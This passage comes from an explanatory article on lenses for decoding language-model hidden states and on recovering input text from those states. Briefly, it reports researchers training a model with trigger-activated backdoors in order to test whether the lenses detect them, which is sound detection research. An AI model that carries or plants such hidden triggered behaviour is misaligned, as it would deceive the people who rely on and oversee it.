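2. Pick one coordinate i of the final state and add up its values over all positions. Use backpropagation, the method that training uses to compute gradients, to find how this sum depends on the hidden state at every layer and position.
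3. Average these gradients over the positions. The result for each layer is row i of that prompt's matrix.
4. Repeat for all d coordinates to complete the matrices.
5. Average the matrices over all prompts to get one J_ℓ per layer.

In practice they stop at the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which makes the readouts slightly cleaner.

Fitting the Jacobian lens takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. For a model with d = 4,096, 1,000 prompts would take about 4.1 million backward passes, although these run in batches and each one gives gradients for all layers. Each readout then takes one extra matrix multiplication. The method needs no labelled data, and ten prompts were enough for it to recover more intermediate concepts than the logit lens and the tuned lens.

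*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the reference code sums the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. If every pair of positions counts equally, the difference changes J_ℓ only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, because hidden states there have unusual statistics.

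The size of J_ℓ has little meaning in itself. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) explains that one can rewrite a network to double the hidden states at some layer without changing the function it computes. The Jacobian at that layer then halves, so J_ℓ h_ℓ and the readout stay the same. A larger J_ℓ at one layer than at another is therefore not evidence that the layer matters more.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the hidden state at layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues use these directions to edit the hidden state as well as to decode it. To replace "spider" with "ant", for example, they measure how much of each token's direction the hidden state contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged.

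### Why the two lenses disagree

Suppose a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has. It first computes an intermediate concept, "spider", which later layers use to produce the answer, "eight". Let x be the amount of "spider" in the hidden state and y the amount of "eight". The concept is present (x = 1) in 10% of contexts and absent (x = 0) in the rest. The later layers leave x unchanged and add 3 · max(0, x − 0.5) to y, which starts at zero. When x = 1, they add 1.5, so the final state has more "eight" than "spider" and the model answers correctly.

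A map fitted to the output must give y = 0 when x = 0 and y = 1.5 when x = 1. The line y = 1.5x does both, so training can make the map match the model perfectly. At x = 1, this map gives 1.5 for "eight" and 1 for "spider", so it ranks the answer, "eight", highest even though the model hasn't computed it yet at layer ℓ.

The Jacobian lens uses the average slope instead. The slope of y is 3 in the 10% of contexts where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.3. At x = 1, the lens gives 0.3 for "eight" and 1 for "spider", so it ranks the intermediate, "spider", higher.

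| Map applied at x = 1 | "spider" | "eight" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the output | 1 | 1.5 | eight |
| Jacobian averaged over all contexts | 1 | 0.3 | spider |
| Jacobian from this context alone | 1 | 3 | eight |

The last row shows that the averaging is essential. In this context, a small increase in "spider" raises "eight" by three times as much. That effect shrinks in the average because the step from "spider" to "eight" is inactive in most contexts, whereas the residual stream carries "spider" forward in all of them. If the concept were present in more than a third of contexts, the average slope would exceed 1 and the Jacobian lens would output "eight" too. The lens therefore has no built-in way to distinguish an intermediate from an answer, and it favours the intermediate because the steps that use it are rarely active.

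*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) proves that the two approaches agree if the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), because the average Jacobian then exactly equals the slope of a least-squares fit. In the example, the lenses disagree because x is either fully on or fully off. If x instead followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance, both methods would give a slope of about 0.27, and both lenses would output "spider". The theorem doesn't quite cover the tuned lens, which minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error and targets only the next token.

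Yan and colleagues also identified two sources of error in using the average Jacobian to estimate the final states. No linear map can match a curved function, and the hidden states of real models aren't Gaussian. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller at layers closer to the output.

Averaging also largely cancels out any direction that raises a token's score in some contexts and lowers it in others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that a Jacobian is accurate only near the hidden state where it is computed, whereas the lens averages Jacobians over many hidden states. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, who use the lens in their own experiments, the paper's main result is that the lens preferentially finds directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A concept that the model uses in only one narrow way could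 easily be missing from the readout.

### Comparing the lenses on known intermediates

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The concept was always a single token that was neither in the input nor the next token. The sets contained:

- factual questions that take two steps;
- prompts in other languages, for which the model might use an English word internally;
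- passages that suggest a concept without naming it;
- arithmetic with several operations;
- first lines of rhyming couplets;
- misspelled words.

For each prompt, they checked whether the intermediate appeared among the top k tokens at any layer, and combined the results for many values of k into one score. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and unnamed concepts, but substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost none of the intermediates for unnamed concepts and couplets. In those two sets, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token gave no useful information.

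One of their example prompts is about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at increasing depth. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but at depths below 58% it showed only meaningless fragments. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, much as the fitted map in the spider example jumped to "eight". "Mars" appeared in some of the tuned lens's readouts, but at lower ranks.

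Counting a success at any layer favors a lens whose readouts change with depth, because a lens that gives the same answer at every layer has fewer chances to show anything else. But giving the same answer at every layer is a real fault when someone is trying to follow the steps of a computation.

A lens can also decode a concept from a hidden state without having found the direction that the model uses for it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state and measured how much the output changed. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output distribution about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing either of the other lenses' directions. They then swapped one intermediate concept for another and checked whether the model's top token became the answer that fits the new concept. It did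 so substantially more often with the Jacobian lens, at all three model sizes they tried.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | None | Trained to match the output | Average effect of small changes |
| Recovery of known intermediates | Second | Lowest overall | Highest on all six sets |
| Effect of removing an intermediate (two-step questions) | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
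| Agreement with the next token | Between the others at most depths | Best at every depth | Worst |

The swaps are stronger evidence than the readouts, but they don't always work. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article published on Hugging Face, describes one swap that replaced "spider" with "ant" and changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. It also gives results for a larger set of swaps, such as France to China, where the answer should change to Beijing, Chinese or Asia depending on the question. The right new answer appeared in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. The lens's directions are therefore related to the ones the model uses, but probably not identical.

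The order reverses for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, as its training objective would suggest. The Jacobian lens was the worst, and through most of the network its readouts were further from the model's output than the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since they designed the lens to show what the model is working with rather than what it will output next. The tuned lens is therefore better for following the prediction through the layers, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding the intermediate steps.

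The logit lens remains useful for both purposes, and Gurnee and colleagues found it more helpful than the tuned lens for inspecting internal computation. In the first third of the network, no two of the three lenses agree. Between 38% and 58% of depth, the logit and Jacobian lenses' directions for the same token become more similar (their average cosine similarity rises from near 0 to about 0.7), but the two lenses still rarely agree on the top token. The logit lens's readouts converge on the Jacobian lens's between about 62% and 92% of depth, and all three lenses agree in the last few layers.

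### Do other models give similar results?

*J-Space* compares the two untrained lenses on Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" is the top token at layers 22 to 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This is only one prompt, but Gurnee and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in Claude.

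The results may not extend to much smaller models. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and leave open how the structure they found depends on model size. Judging by its title, the LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt on a model far smaller than theirs.

Even where the lens works, a high rank doesn't mean that a word is one of the main components of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues also describe hidden states as a positively weighted sum of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. *Gathered, Not Admitted* compares these weights with the ranks in the readout and finds a correlation of only 0.24. The weight of the concept in question was exactly zero in 90.9% of cases. This may be partly because related tokens have similar directions, so "spiders" can rank high because the state contains "spider", even if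 "spiders" has zero weight.

The readout is also limited to single tokens. Barez and colleagues list this as a weakness of all three lenses, because many concepts take several tokens to name.

### Better coordinates or later tokens?

Unlike the logit lens, the Jacobian lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers and counts effects on later tokens as well as the next one. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model may retrieve "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where the word is very unlikely to come next but quite likely to come soon. A lens that counts later tokens can therefore rank "basketball" highly even if it doesn't correct for changes in coordinates.

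Gurnee and colleagues tested versions of their lens that count only the effect on the same position, or only effects on later ones. They also tried holding the attention weights fixed, and taking medians instead of means. They describe the results as fairly consistent. An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to review the work concluded from the same comparison that most of the gain comes from counting later tokens, since the versions restricted to one position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. The reviewer added that the scores might understate the value of better coordinates, because an intermediate counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, and many remain visible in late layers, where the logit lens already works well.

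Results on Qwen3-8B are more mixed. Yan and colleagues computed the squared size of the Jacobian, which they call its energy, for every pair of positions t and t′. A small share of pairs has most of the energy, mainly those where t′ is at or near t and those involving a few positions that affect or respond to many others. The team then built lenses from different subsets of pairs and counted how many combinations of layer and position had a known intermediate among the top ten tokens.

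| Position pairs used | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.60 |
| Top 20% by energy | 22.14 |
| Top 10% by energy | 22.00 |
| Top 1% by energy | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 15.02 |

The lens that used only same-position effects found 91% as many intermediates as the full lens, so later tokens don't seem essential here. But Yan and colleagues didn't include the logit lens in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the Jacobian lens's advantage over it remains when only same-position effects are used. They also counted intermediates at every layer and position, whereas the original test looked at one position per prompt. At most, the results show that both kinds of effect contribute. If the reviewer is right about Claude, the Jacobian lens's higher scores are weaker evidence of a change in coordinates between layers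 than they first appear.

The same-position lens was only slightly better at predicting the next token. Counting back from the output, it ranked the correct next token first for an average of 1.00 consecutive layers, compared with 0.94 for the full lens. So on this model, at least, including later tokens only slightly worsens next-token prediction.

### Refinements to the Jacobian lens

The table also shows energy filtering, the simplest refinement of late 2026. Keeping the 20% of position pairs with the most energy raised the average count by 18%, presumably because the other pairs add mostly noise. The count rose substantially for prompts in other languages (40.07 to 48.40) and for arithmetic (12.82 to 17.36), but fell slightly for two-step questions (16.58 to 16.35). Keeping too few pairs made the lens worse. Yan and colleagues present the work as unfinished.

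According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens deals with noise differently, by sorting the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian separately within each one. The final matrix is a weighted sum of the eight averages. The method chooses the weights using questions with a known intermediate step. For example, when the question is how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or even negative weights. The result is still one matrix per layer, so a readout takes no more computation than with a single average.

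Fitting the weights to known intermediates gives the J++-lens an advantage on tests of the same kind. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a more independent test. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on, and decoded the change in the model's weights into tokens. They then checked how highly each lens ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour. The J++-lens ranked it higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. For a model that had learned to bring up whales, the best whale-related word ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and 1st with the J++-lens. The ordinary Jacobian lens often did well at individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers, so those tokens ranked higher when the layers were combined. These tests decoded differences in weights, so they don't directly show how well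 the J++-lens reads ordinary hidden states.

The R-lens, which *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* introduces, keeps the averaging and changes how the gradients pass backwards through each layer. Small errors in a linear approximation can build up over dozens of layers, and the R-lens uses three rules from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, to limit this:

- It treats the scale factor in each normalization as a constant.
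- Many feed-forward blocks use the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats σ(x) as a constant, so the function becomes a simple multiplication.
- Where a block multiplies two quantities a and b, it halves the gradient to each. Multiplying each quantity by its ordinary gradient and adding the results gives 2ab, twice the actual product, while halving gives ab.

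The R-lens recovered more intermediates than the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest standard model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that uses only some of its weights for each token). The gain grew with model size, and much of it came from clearer readouts in the early layers. It was largest on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the R-lens also holds constant the coefficients that mix the four residual streams.

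Because of these rules, the R-lens no longer measures the true effect of a small change, so interventions are needed to test whether its directions affect the model's output. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate answer usually lowered accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens or logit lens direction. The only exceptions were two of the smaller mixture-of-experts models, when the removal covered just the first half of the layers. The J++-lens also computes its Jacobians with relevance propagation, so its gains come from both clustering and changed gradients.

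### Training lenses for very large models

Tuned lenses have improved too, mainly in cost. A full translator has d² + d parameters, and a set of them for every part of a large model can approach half the size of the model itself. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, replace the full matrix with the identity plus a correction of low rank:

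A_ℓ = I + (α/r) · B_ℓ C_ℓ

Here B_ℓ is a d × r matrix, C_ℓ is an r × d matrix, and α is a fixed scale. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, six such translators have about 19% as many parameters in total as one full translator. This reduction makes it practical to decode the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks as well as the residual stream.

They also reduced the memory and time needed to compute the training loss, which normally compares probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. One version compares only the model's most probable tokens. On GPT-2 Small, using the top 256 cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes and made training 1.59 times as fast, while the KL divergence at the last layer rose from 0.043 to 0.054. This version did poorly on early layers, so they developed another that also samples from the remaining tokens and corrects for the sampling.

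With these methods they trained 482 lenses for LLaMA-3.3-70B, six per layer plus two. They also ran eight training steps on the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, which showed that training is possible at that size but did not produce a usable lens. The low-rank lenses lose some accuracy. On GPT-2 Small, they agreed with full lenses on the top token at about 70% of positions, averaged over layers, and agreement was lowest at layer 0.

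The low-rank lenses also show that a learned matrix doesn't necessarily describe how the model's coordinates change. When Pettyjohn and colleagues cut a full translator down to rank 64, its KL divergence from the model's output at the last layer rose by 54%. A translator trained at rank 64 from the start had a KL divergence within 7% of the full one's. Two very different matrices can therefore predict the output almost equally well, because they only have to agree on hidden states that the model actually produces, and only in ways that affect the output.

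Decoding every component also let them compare where a behaviour is visible with where one can change it. In their case studies, such as locating toxic content and correcting two-step reasoning, interventions did not necessarily work best on the components with the clearest readouts.

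## Can the exact input be recovered from a hidden state?

When a lens doesn't show the input token, the hidden state may still contain it in a form that the lens can't decode. Comparing the state with the rows of the embedding matrix shows which token it most resembles. A probe is a small model trained to predict the token from the state. Inversion searches for the whole input that produced the state. These methods often give different results. In a causal model, the state after almost any layer determines the entire text up to its position, even where it no longer resembles the input token.

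### Nearest embeddings and trained probes

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran 21,723 tokens through the 12-layer BERT-base. For each hidden state, they searched the same passage for the token with the most similar starting vector. This usually found the right token up to about layer 4, then failed more and more often. But when they first applied a trained linear map from hidden states to starting vectors, the search found the right token for 93% of positions at the last layer.

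The test was easier than picking a token from the whole vocabulary, because each passage had only 26 to 92 tokens to choose from. BERT's starting vectors also include the position, so a state could in principle match its starting vector on position alone. Position is probably not the main reason for the matches, since earlier work found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

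The way hidden states encode the token's identity changed with depth. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while a map trained on layer 12 recovered 94% at that layer and generally did even better on earlier layers. Perhaps some directions represent the token throughout the network, while others do so only in early layers. A map trained on layer 12 could then use only the directions that persist, whereas a map trained on layer 1 would also rely on directions that later layers overwrite.

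Brunner and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each input token influences each state. The token at the state's own position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the influence after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had more influence than this one at 30% of positions. A token can therefore be easy to recover from a state that depends mostly on other tokens.

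In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) searched the whole vocabulary for the embedding nearest to each hidden state, without training a map. Their model was a BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the state at "ashamed" was closest to the embedding of "ashamed" through layer 9, with "embarrassed" and "shame" usually next. At layer 10, a separator marker became the nearest token. By layer 12, the other nearest tokens were "2005", "courses", "1985" and "productive", and the states at many other words in the review were closest to "scenery". Fine-tuning probably explains much of this, because classification doesn't require the last states to stay close to any token's embedding.

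They also replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in the embedding table and measured how far the hidden states moved. Over 500 reviews, the average distance grew with depth, except at the last layer. If the model were discarding the exact wording, these small differences would probably shrink.

### Why different prompts give different states

A failed probe can't show that information is missing, because a better probe might find it. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) instead proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same final hidden state at the last token. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective, and only an injective function can be inverted without ambiguity.

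Their theorem applies to causal transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, under these conditions:

- Every component is real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. Softmax and the common activation function GELU qualify, as does normalization with a small positive constant in the denominator. The activation function ReLU, which has a kink at zero, doesn't.
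- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1 and batches of any size.

If r(s) is the final state at the last token of prompt s, then with probability 1, for all prompts s and s′ within the maximum length:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s) ≠ r(s′)

A toy model shows why two different prompts are so unlikely to end in the same hidden state. Each token's embedding is a single number, with a = 1 and b = 2, and each state is the current token's embedding plus half of the previous state. The prompt "b" ends in state 2, and the prompt "b a" ends in 1 + ½ · 2, which is also 2. The states match only because b's embedding is exactly twice a's. With b = 2.1, the final states are 2.1 and 2.05. Embeddings drawn from a continuous distribution have zero probability of having this exact ratio.

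The proof extends this reasoning to real transformers. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. So it is enough to find one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final states. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, switching off the layers works, because the final state is then just the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.

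So the set of weights that makes a given pair of inputs collide has zero volume. Because there are finitely many pairs, the set of weights that causes at least one collision also has zero volume, and random initialization avoids it with probability 1. A gradient step can stretch and bend regions of weight space, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one with zero volume. Training therefore has zero probability of producing a collision.

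Parts of a transformer lose information. Normalization, for example, gives a vector and its double practically the same output. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only requires a transformer to distinguish the finite set of vectors that real prompts produce, not all possible vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes language models as invertible only in this restricted sense.

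### Collisions in real models

Real training doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the proof to each layer separately and to smooth optimizers such as Adam, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision arithmetic, which are both common. Experiments are therefore also needed to test whether collisions occur in practice.

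Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none at any layer of any model they tested. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. In Gemma3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, and again none collided. The tested prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but they include some of those most likely to collide.

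von Strauss found a similar increase in distance with depth in Llama and Qwen models, but it mostly disappeared after dividing by the average length of the states, which also grows with depth. So the growing distances don't mean that deeper layers distinguish prompts better.

A computer stores each number with limited precision, so two states that differ in theory can collide, meaning they become identical when rounded. In von Strauss's tests, rounding the states to 8 bits per coordinate caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers. The rounding was crude. It used one step size per layer, set by the largest coordinate, so a single outlier could make the step large enough to round many smaller coordinates to zero. Rounding the weights is less harmful, and Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with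 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

Some prompts are hard to tell apart from their hidden states even at ordinary numerical precision. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that the final states of two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, if the prompts differ only by one extra repeat of the last token and the effect of position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the final states for two such strings of ones was near the limit of machine precision at about 50 tokens.

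For example, suppose a prompt has a single 0 followed by ones, and an attention head spreads its weight evenly. The 0 gets a weight of 1/300 in a prompt of 300 tokens and 1/301 in a prompt of 301. In bfloat16, a number format that many language models use, both weights round to the same number. The theorem rules out states that are exactly equal in unlimited precision, but not states too close for a computer to distinguish. Long repetitive prompts are unusual, however, and the tests on ordinary text found nothing similar.

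### Recovering the input one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position. In a causal model, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. Once the earlier tokens are known, SIPIT can find the current one by running the model with each candidate until the resulting state matches the observed one.

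In the toy model with b = 2.1, the prompt "b a" produces the states 2.1 and 2.05. SIPIT recovers it as follows:

| Position | Known prefix | Observed state | State if a | State if b | State if c | Recovered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 5 | b |
| 2 | b | 2.05 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 6.05 | a |

Choosing the token with the nearest embedding would wrongly give b at the second position, since the state there, 2.05, is much closer to b's embedding (2.1) than to a's (1). The state fully determines the token, but only someone who knows the prefix and can run the model can easily tell which token it is.

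Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T · |V| trials, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million trials, whereas testing every possible 20-token prompt would take about 10⁹⁴. SIPIT reduces the number of trials further by using gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

It also tolerates some noise. If the error in the observed state is less than half the smallest distance between two candidates' states, the correct token is still the closest match. At the second position of the example, the smallest distance is 1.1, so any error below 0.55 would still give the correct token.

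On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text being plausible. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt. On 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT again recovered every token after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

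The same procedure wouldn't work on a masked model such as BERT, which has no first position to solve on its own.

### What makes recovery hard

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a slower method on GPT-2 Small that shows more clearly where a search goes wrong. They also recovered one position at a time from the last layer's states, but they started with a freely adjustable vector in place of the unknown token rather than testing real tokens. Gradient descent moved this vector until the model's state matched the observed one. They then looked up the nearest token embeddings and tested those candidates in the model.

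All prompts had ten tokens, either from Wikipedia or from C4, a large collection of web text.

| Maximum steps | Maximum candidates | Text | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 10.0% |
| 600 | 100 | C4 | 35.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 66.9% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 97.5% |

In a comparison on 100 of the C4 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and took 0.65 seconds per token. The most thorough version of the paper's own method recovered 96% and took 30.6 seconds per token.

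One mistake usually leads to more, because the search at later positions then starts from the wrong prefix. With 1,000 steps, about 150 of the 450 prompts failed, producing 542 wrong tokens in total. The most frequent failures were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to common function words having many close neighbours in the embedding table, so a tiny error in the vector is enough to select the wrong token. Rarer words have more space around them. This is plausible, but these are counts rather than failure rates, so common words would top the list even if every word were equally hard.

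When the method chose a wrong token, the right one usually ranked high among the candidates. The mistake was also easy to detect without the original text. Correct tokens reproduced the observed states with almost no error, whereas the error accumulated by the end of a failed prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger. The states therefore still contained enough information to identify the right tokens, but the search failed to find them.

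Lower recovery from deeper layers should also be read with caution, because it can reflect the search method rather than a loss of the input. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) inverted states from Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, by optimizing the embeddings of the whole prompt. It recovered 52.6% of prompts exactly from layer 2 but only 4.0% from layer 32. At layer 8, it compared two methods on the same states. Optimizing the embeddings directly recovered 6.1% of prompts, while optimizing a bounded combination of basis vectors recovered 48.2%. The direct search was unstable because its gradients grew enormously as they passed back through the layers. SIPIT's running time on GPT-2 Small rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

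### One state or all of them

SIPIT and both gradient-based methods use a state for every position. According to the theorem, the last token's state alone determines the entire prompt, but the theorem doesn't provide an efficient way to find that prompt. Without the earlier states, one can't confirm the first token before moving on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues leave this problem open.

A trained decoder can recover part of the input text from a single hidden state. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert the last token's state into vectors, from which a second language model tries to reconstruct the original text. For 16-token passages from Wikipedia, this method recovered roughly half of the words. Performance collapsed when the training states were paired with unrelated texts, so the decoder wasn't just producing typical Wikipedia sentences.

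However, the decoder fills gaps with plausible guesses. From one state, it correctly identified the text as a list of films submitted for the foreign-language Academy Award, but wrote "80th" instead of "37th" and 14 films instead of 18. Word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones, though the decoder preserved the general topic better. These errors don't contradict the theorem, because a decoder with limited training recovers only what it has learned to extract.

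The best layer for this decoder also varied between models. It was layer 10 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 26 of 28 in Gemma-7B. If depth steadily destroyed information about the input, Gemma-7B's best layer wouldn't be so close to the output.

### Information can be present without being readable

Injectivity at the last layer implies injectivity at every earlier layer when the states at all positions are taken together. If two prompts had identical states at some layer, the remaining layers would compute the same final state for both, which the theorem rules out. A single state at layer 0 doesn't determine the prompt, because it contains only its own token and perhaps the position. Once attention has brought in the other tokens, one state is generally enough. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that a model's next-token probabilities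 almost surely determine the prompt too.

Recoverability therefore can't distinguish an early layer from a late one. If the first layers are an input adapter, they convert the input without erasing it, and an output adapter doesn't erase it either. The theorem also holds for random initial weights, so the prompt can be determined from the states of an untrained transformer, which has no learned division of labour.

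Layers can differ in the format of this information, meaning how simple a decoder can be and still extract it. The format affects the model's own computation as well as researchers' decoding. When GPT-2 copied "plasma" from earlier in the text, it could use only fixed matrices to extract the word, and couldn't run the model on thousands of candidates as SIPIT does. So besides identifying "plasma", which the theorem guarantees, the state held the word in a format that later layers could use.

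Much of what distinguishes one prompt from another may have little effect on the next token. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, estimated the 128 directions in which small changes to a middle-layer state most affect the next-token loss. Across ten models, these directions accounted for about as much of the distance between similar prompts as 128 random directions would, so the differences were not concentrated where the prediction is most sensitive. The result is tentative because, for the larger models, Bell estimated the directions from only 200 examples, and they changed considerably from one half of the data to the other.

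To learn what different layers do, researchers have to limit the decoder and see at which layers it fails. For example, a linear probe may stop recovering the current token within the first few layers, even though SIPIT still could. This failure is evidence that the model has changed how it encodes the token, as the adapter hypothesis predicts, but not that the information is gone.

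## What do the first layers do?

A probe can fail to recover the current token because that token is only part of a word. Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces means north or east. The model has to combine them before it can use the word, and it does much of this in its first layers.

### From fragments to words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether hidden states distinguish words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled the tokens between words but kept each in its usual position, so that "ing" still came last. A classifier labelled each item as a word or nonword by comparing the hidden state at its last token with the four nearest neighbours. In the first layers, the classifier did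 little better than chance (50%). Its accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13 of 32. Accuracy reached only 61% when the classifier used the second-to-last token, so it was not just detecting tokens that often occur together.

This shows that the state encodes whether a word is complete, but not whether it also encodes which word it is. To test that, they split words that normally have a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which row of the input embedding matrix was closest to the state at "ts". From layer 8 on, the closest row was often the one for "cats". The match rate peaked at over 80% at layer 15 and then fell, possibly because the state was starting to represent the next token. When they introduced a typo instead of splitting the word, the state still matched the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at the best layer.

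"Northeastern" has no row in the embedding matrix to compare a hidden state with. Such words were tested with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and lets the model describe it. The prompt was an instruction to repeat a word twice, with the hidden state in place of the word's embedding. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B produced the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it did not produce the right word with a state from any layer. The model may have no unified representation of those words, or Patchscopes may fail to extract it.

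The Patchscopes result complicates the idea that the first layers are an input adapter. The model never received these vectors as input in training, yet it could use a state from layer 5 as if it were an embedding. So the early layers seem to produce something like an embedding for a word that the tokenizer lacks, in a format still fairly close to the input's. Kaplan and colleagues added such words to the model's vocabulary. They mapped the hidden states linearly into the two embedding tables and trained a small correction, leaving the rest of the model frozen. On Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% for the original model.

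The assembly seems to have two steps. First, attention collects the fragments. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first during the initial two or three layers, and then this attention fell by up to about 90%. Single-token words attended less to the preceding token in the early layers and more in later ones.

Feed-forward blocks then supply the full word, and their outputs often matched its embedding a few layers before the hidden state did. To test whether these outputs matter, the team removed the matching ones, which came from about 5% of the layers for each word. For words the team had split, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", the removal reduced the match rate from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random outputs had little or no effect.

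That drop is partly built into the test, because they removed the outputs that pointed towards the embedding they then looked for. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they split country names in two, asked the model for each country's capital, and scored its answers.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Name intact | 95% |
| Name split | 88% |
| Name split, random feed-forward outputs removed | 74% |
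| Name split, outputs matching the country removed | 41% |

The targeted removals did far more damage than the random ones, so the model uses the assembled word. The random removals did some damage too, probably because they disrupted the recall of the fact itself.

### Why a probe loses the fragments

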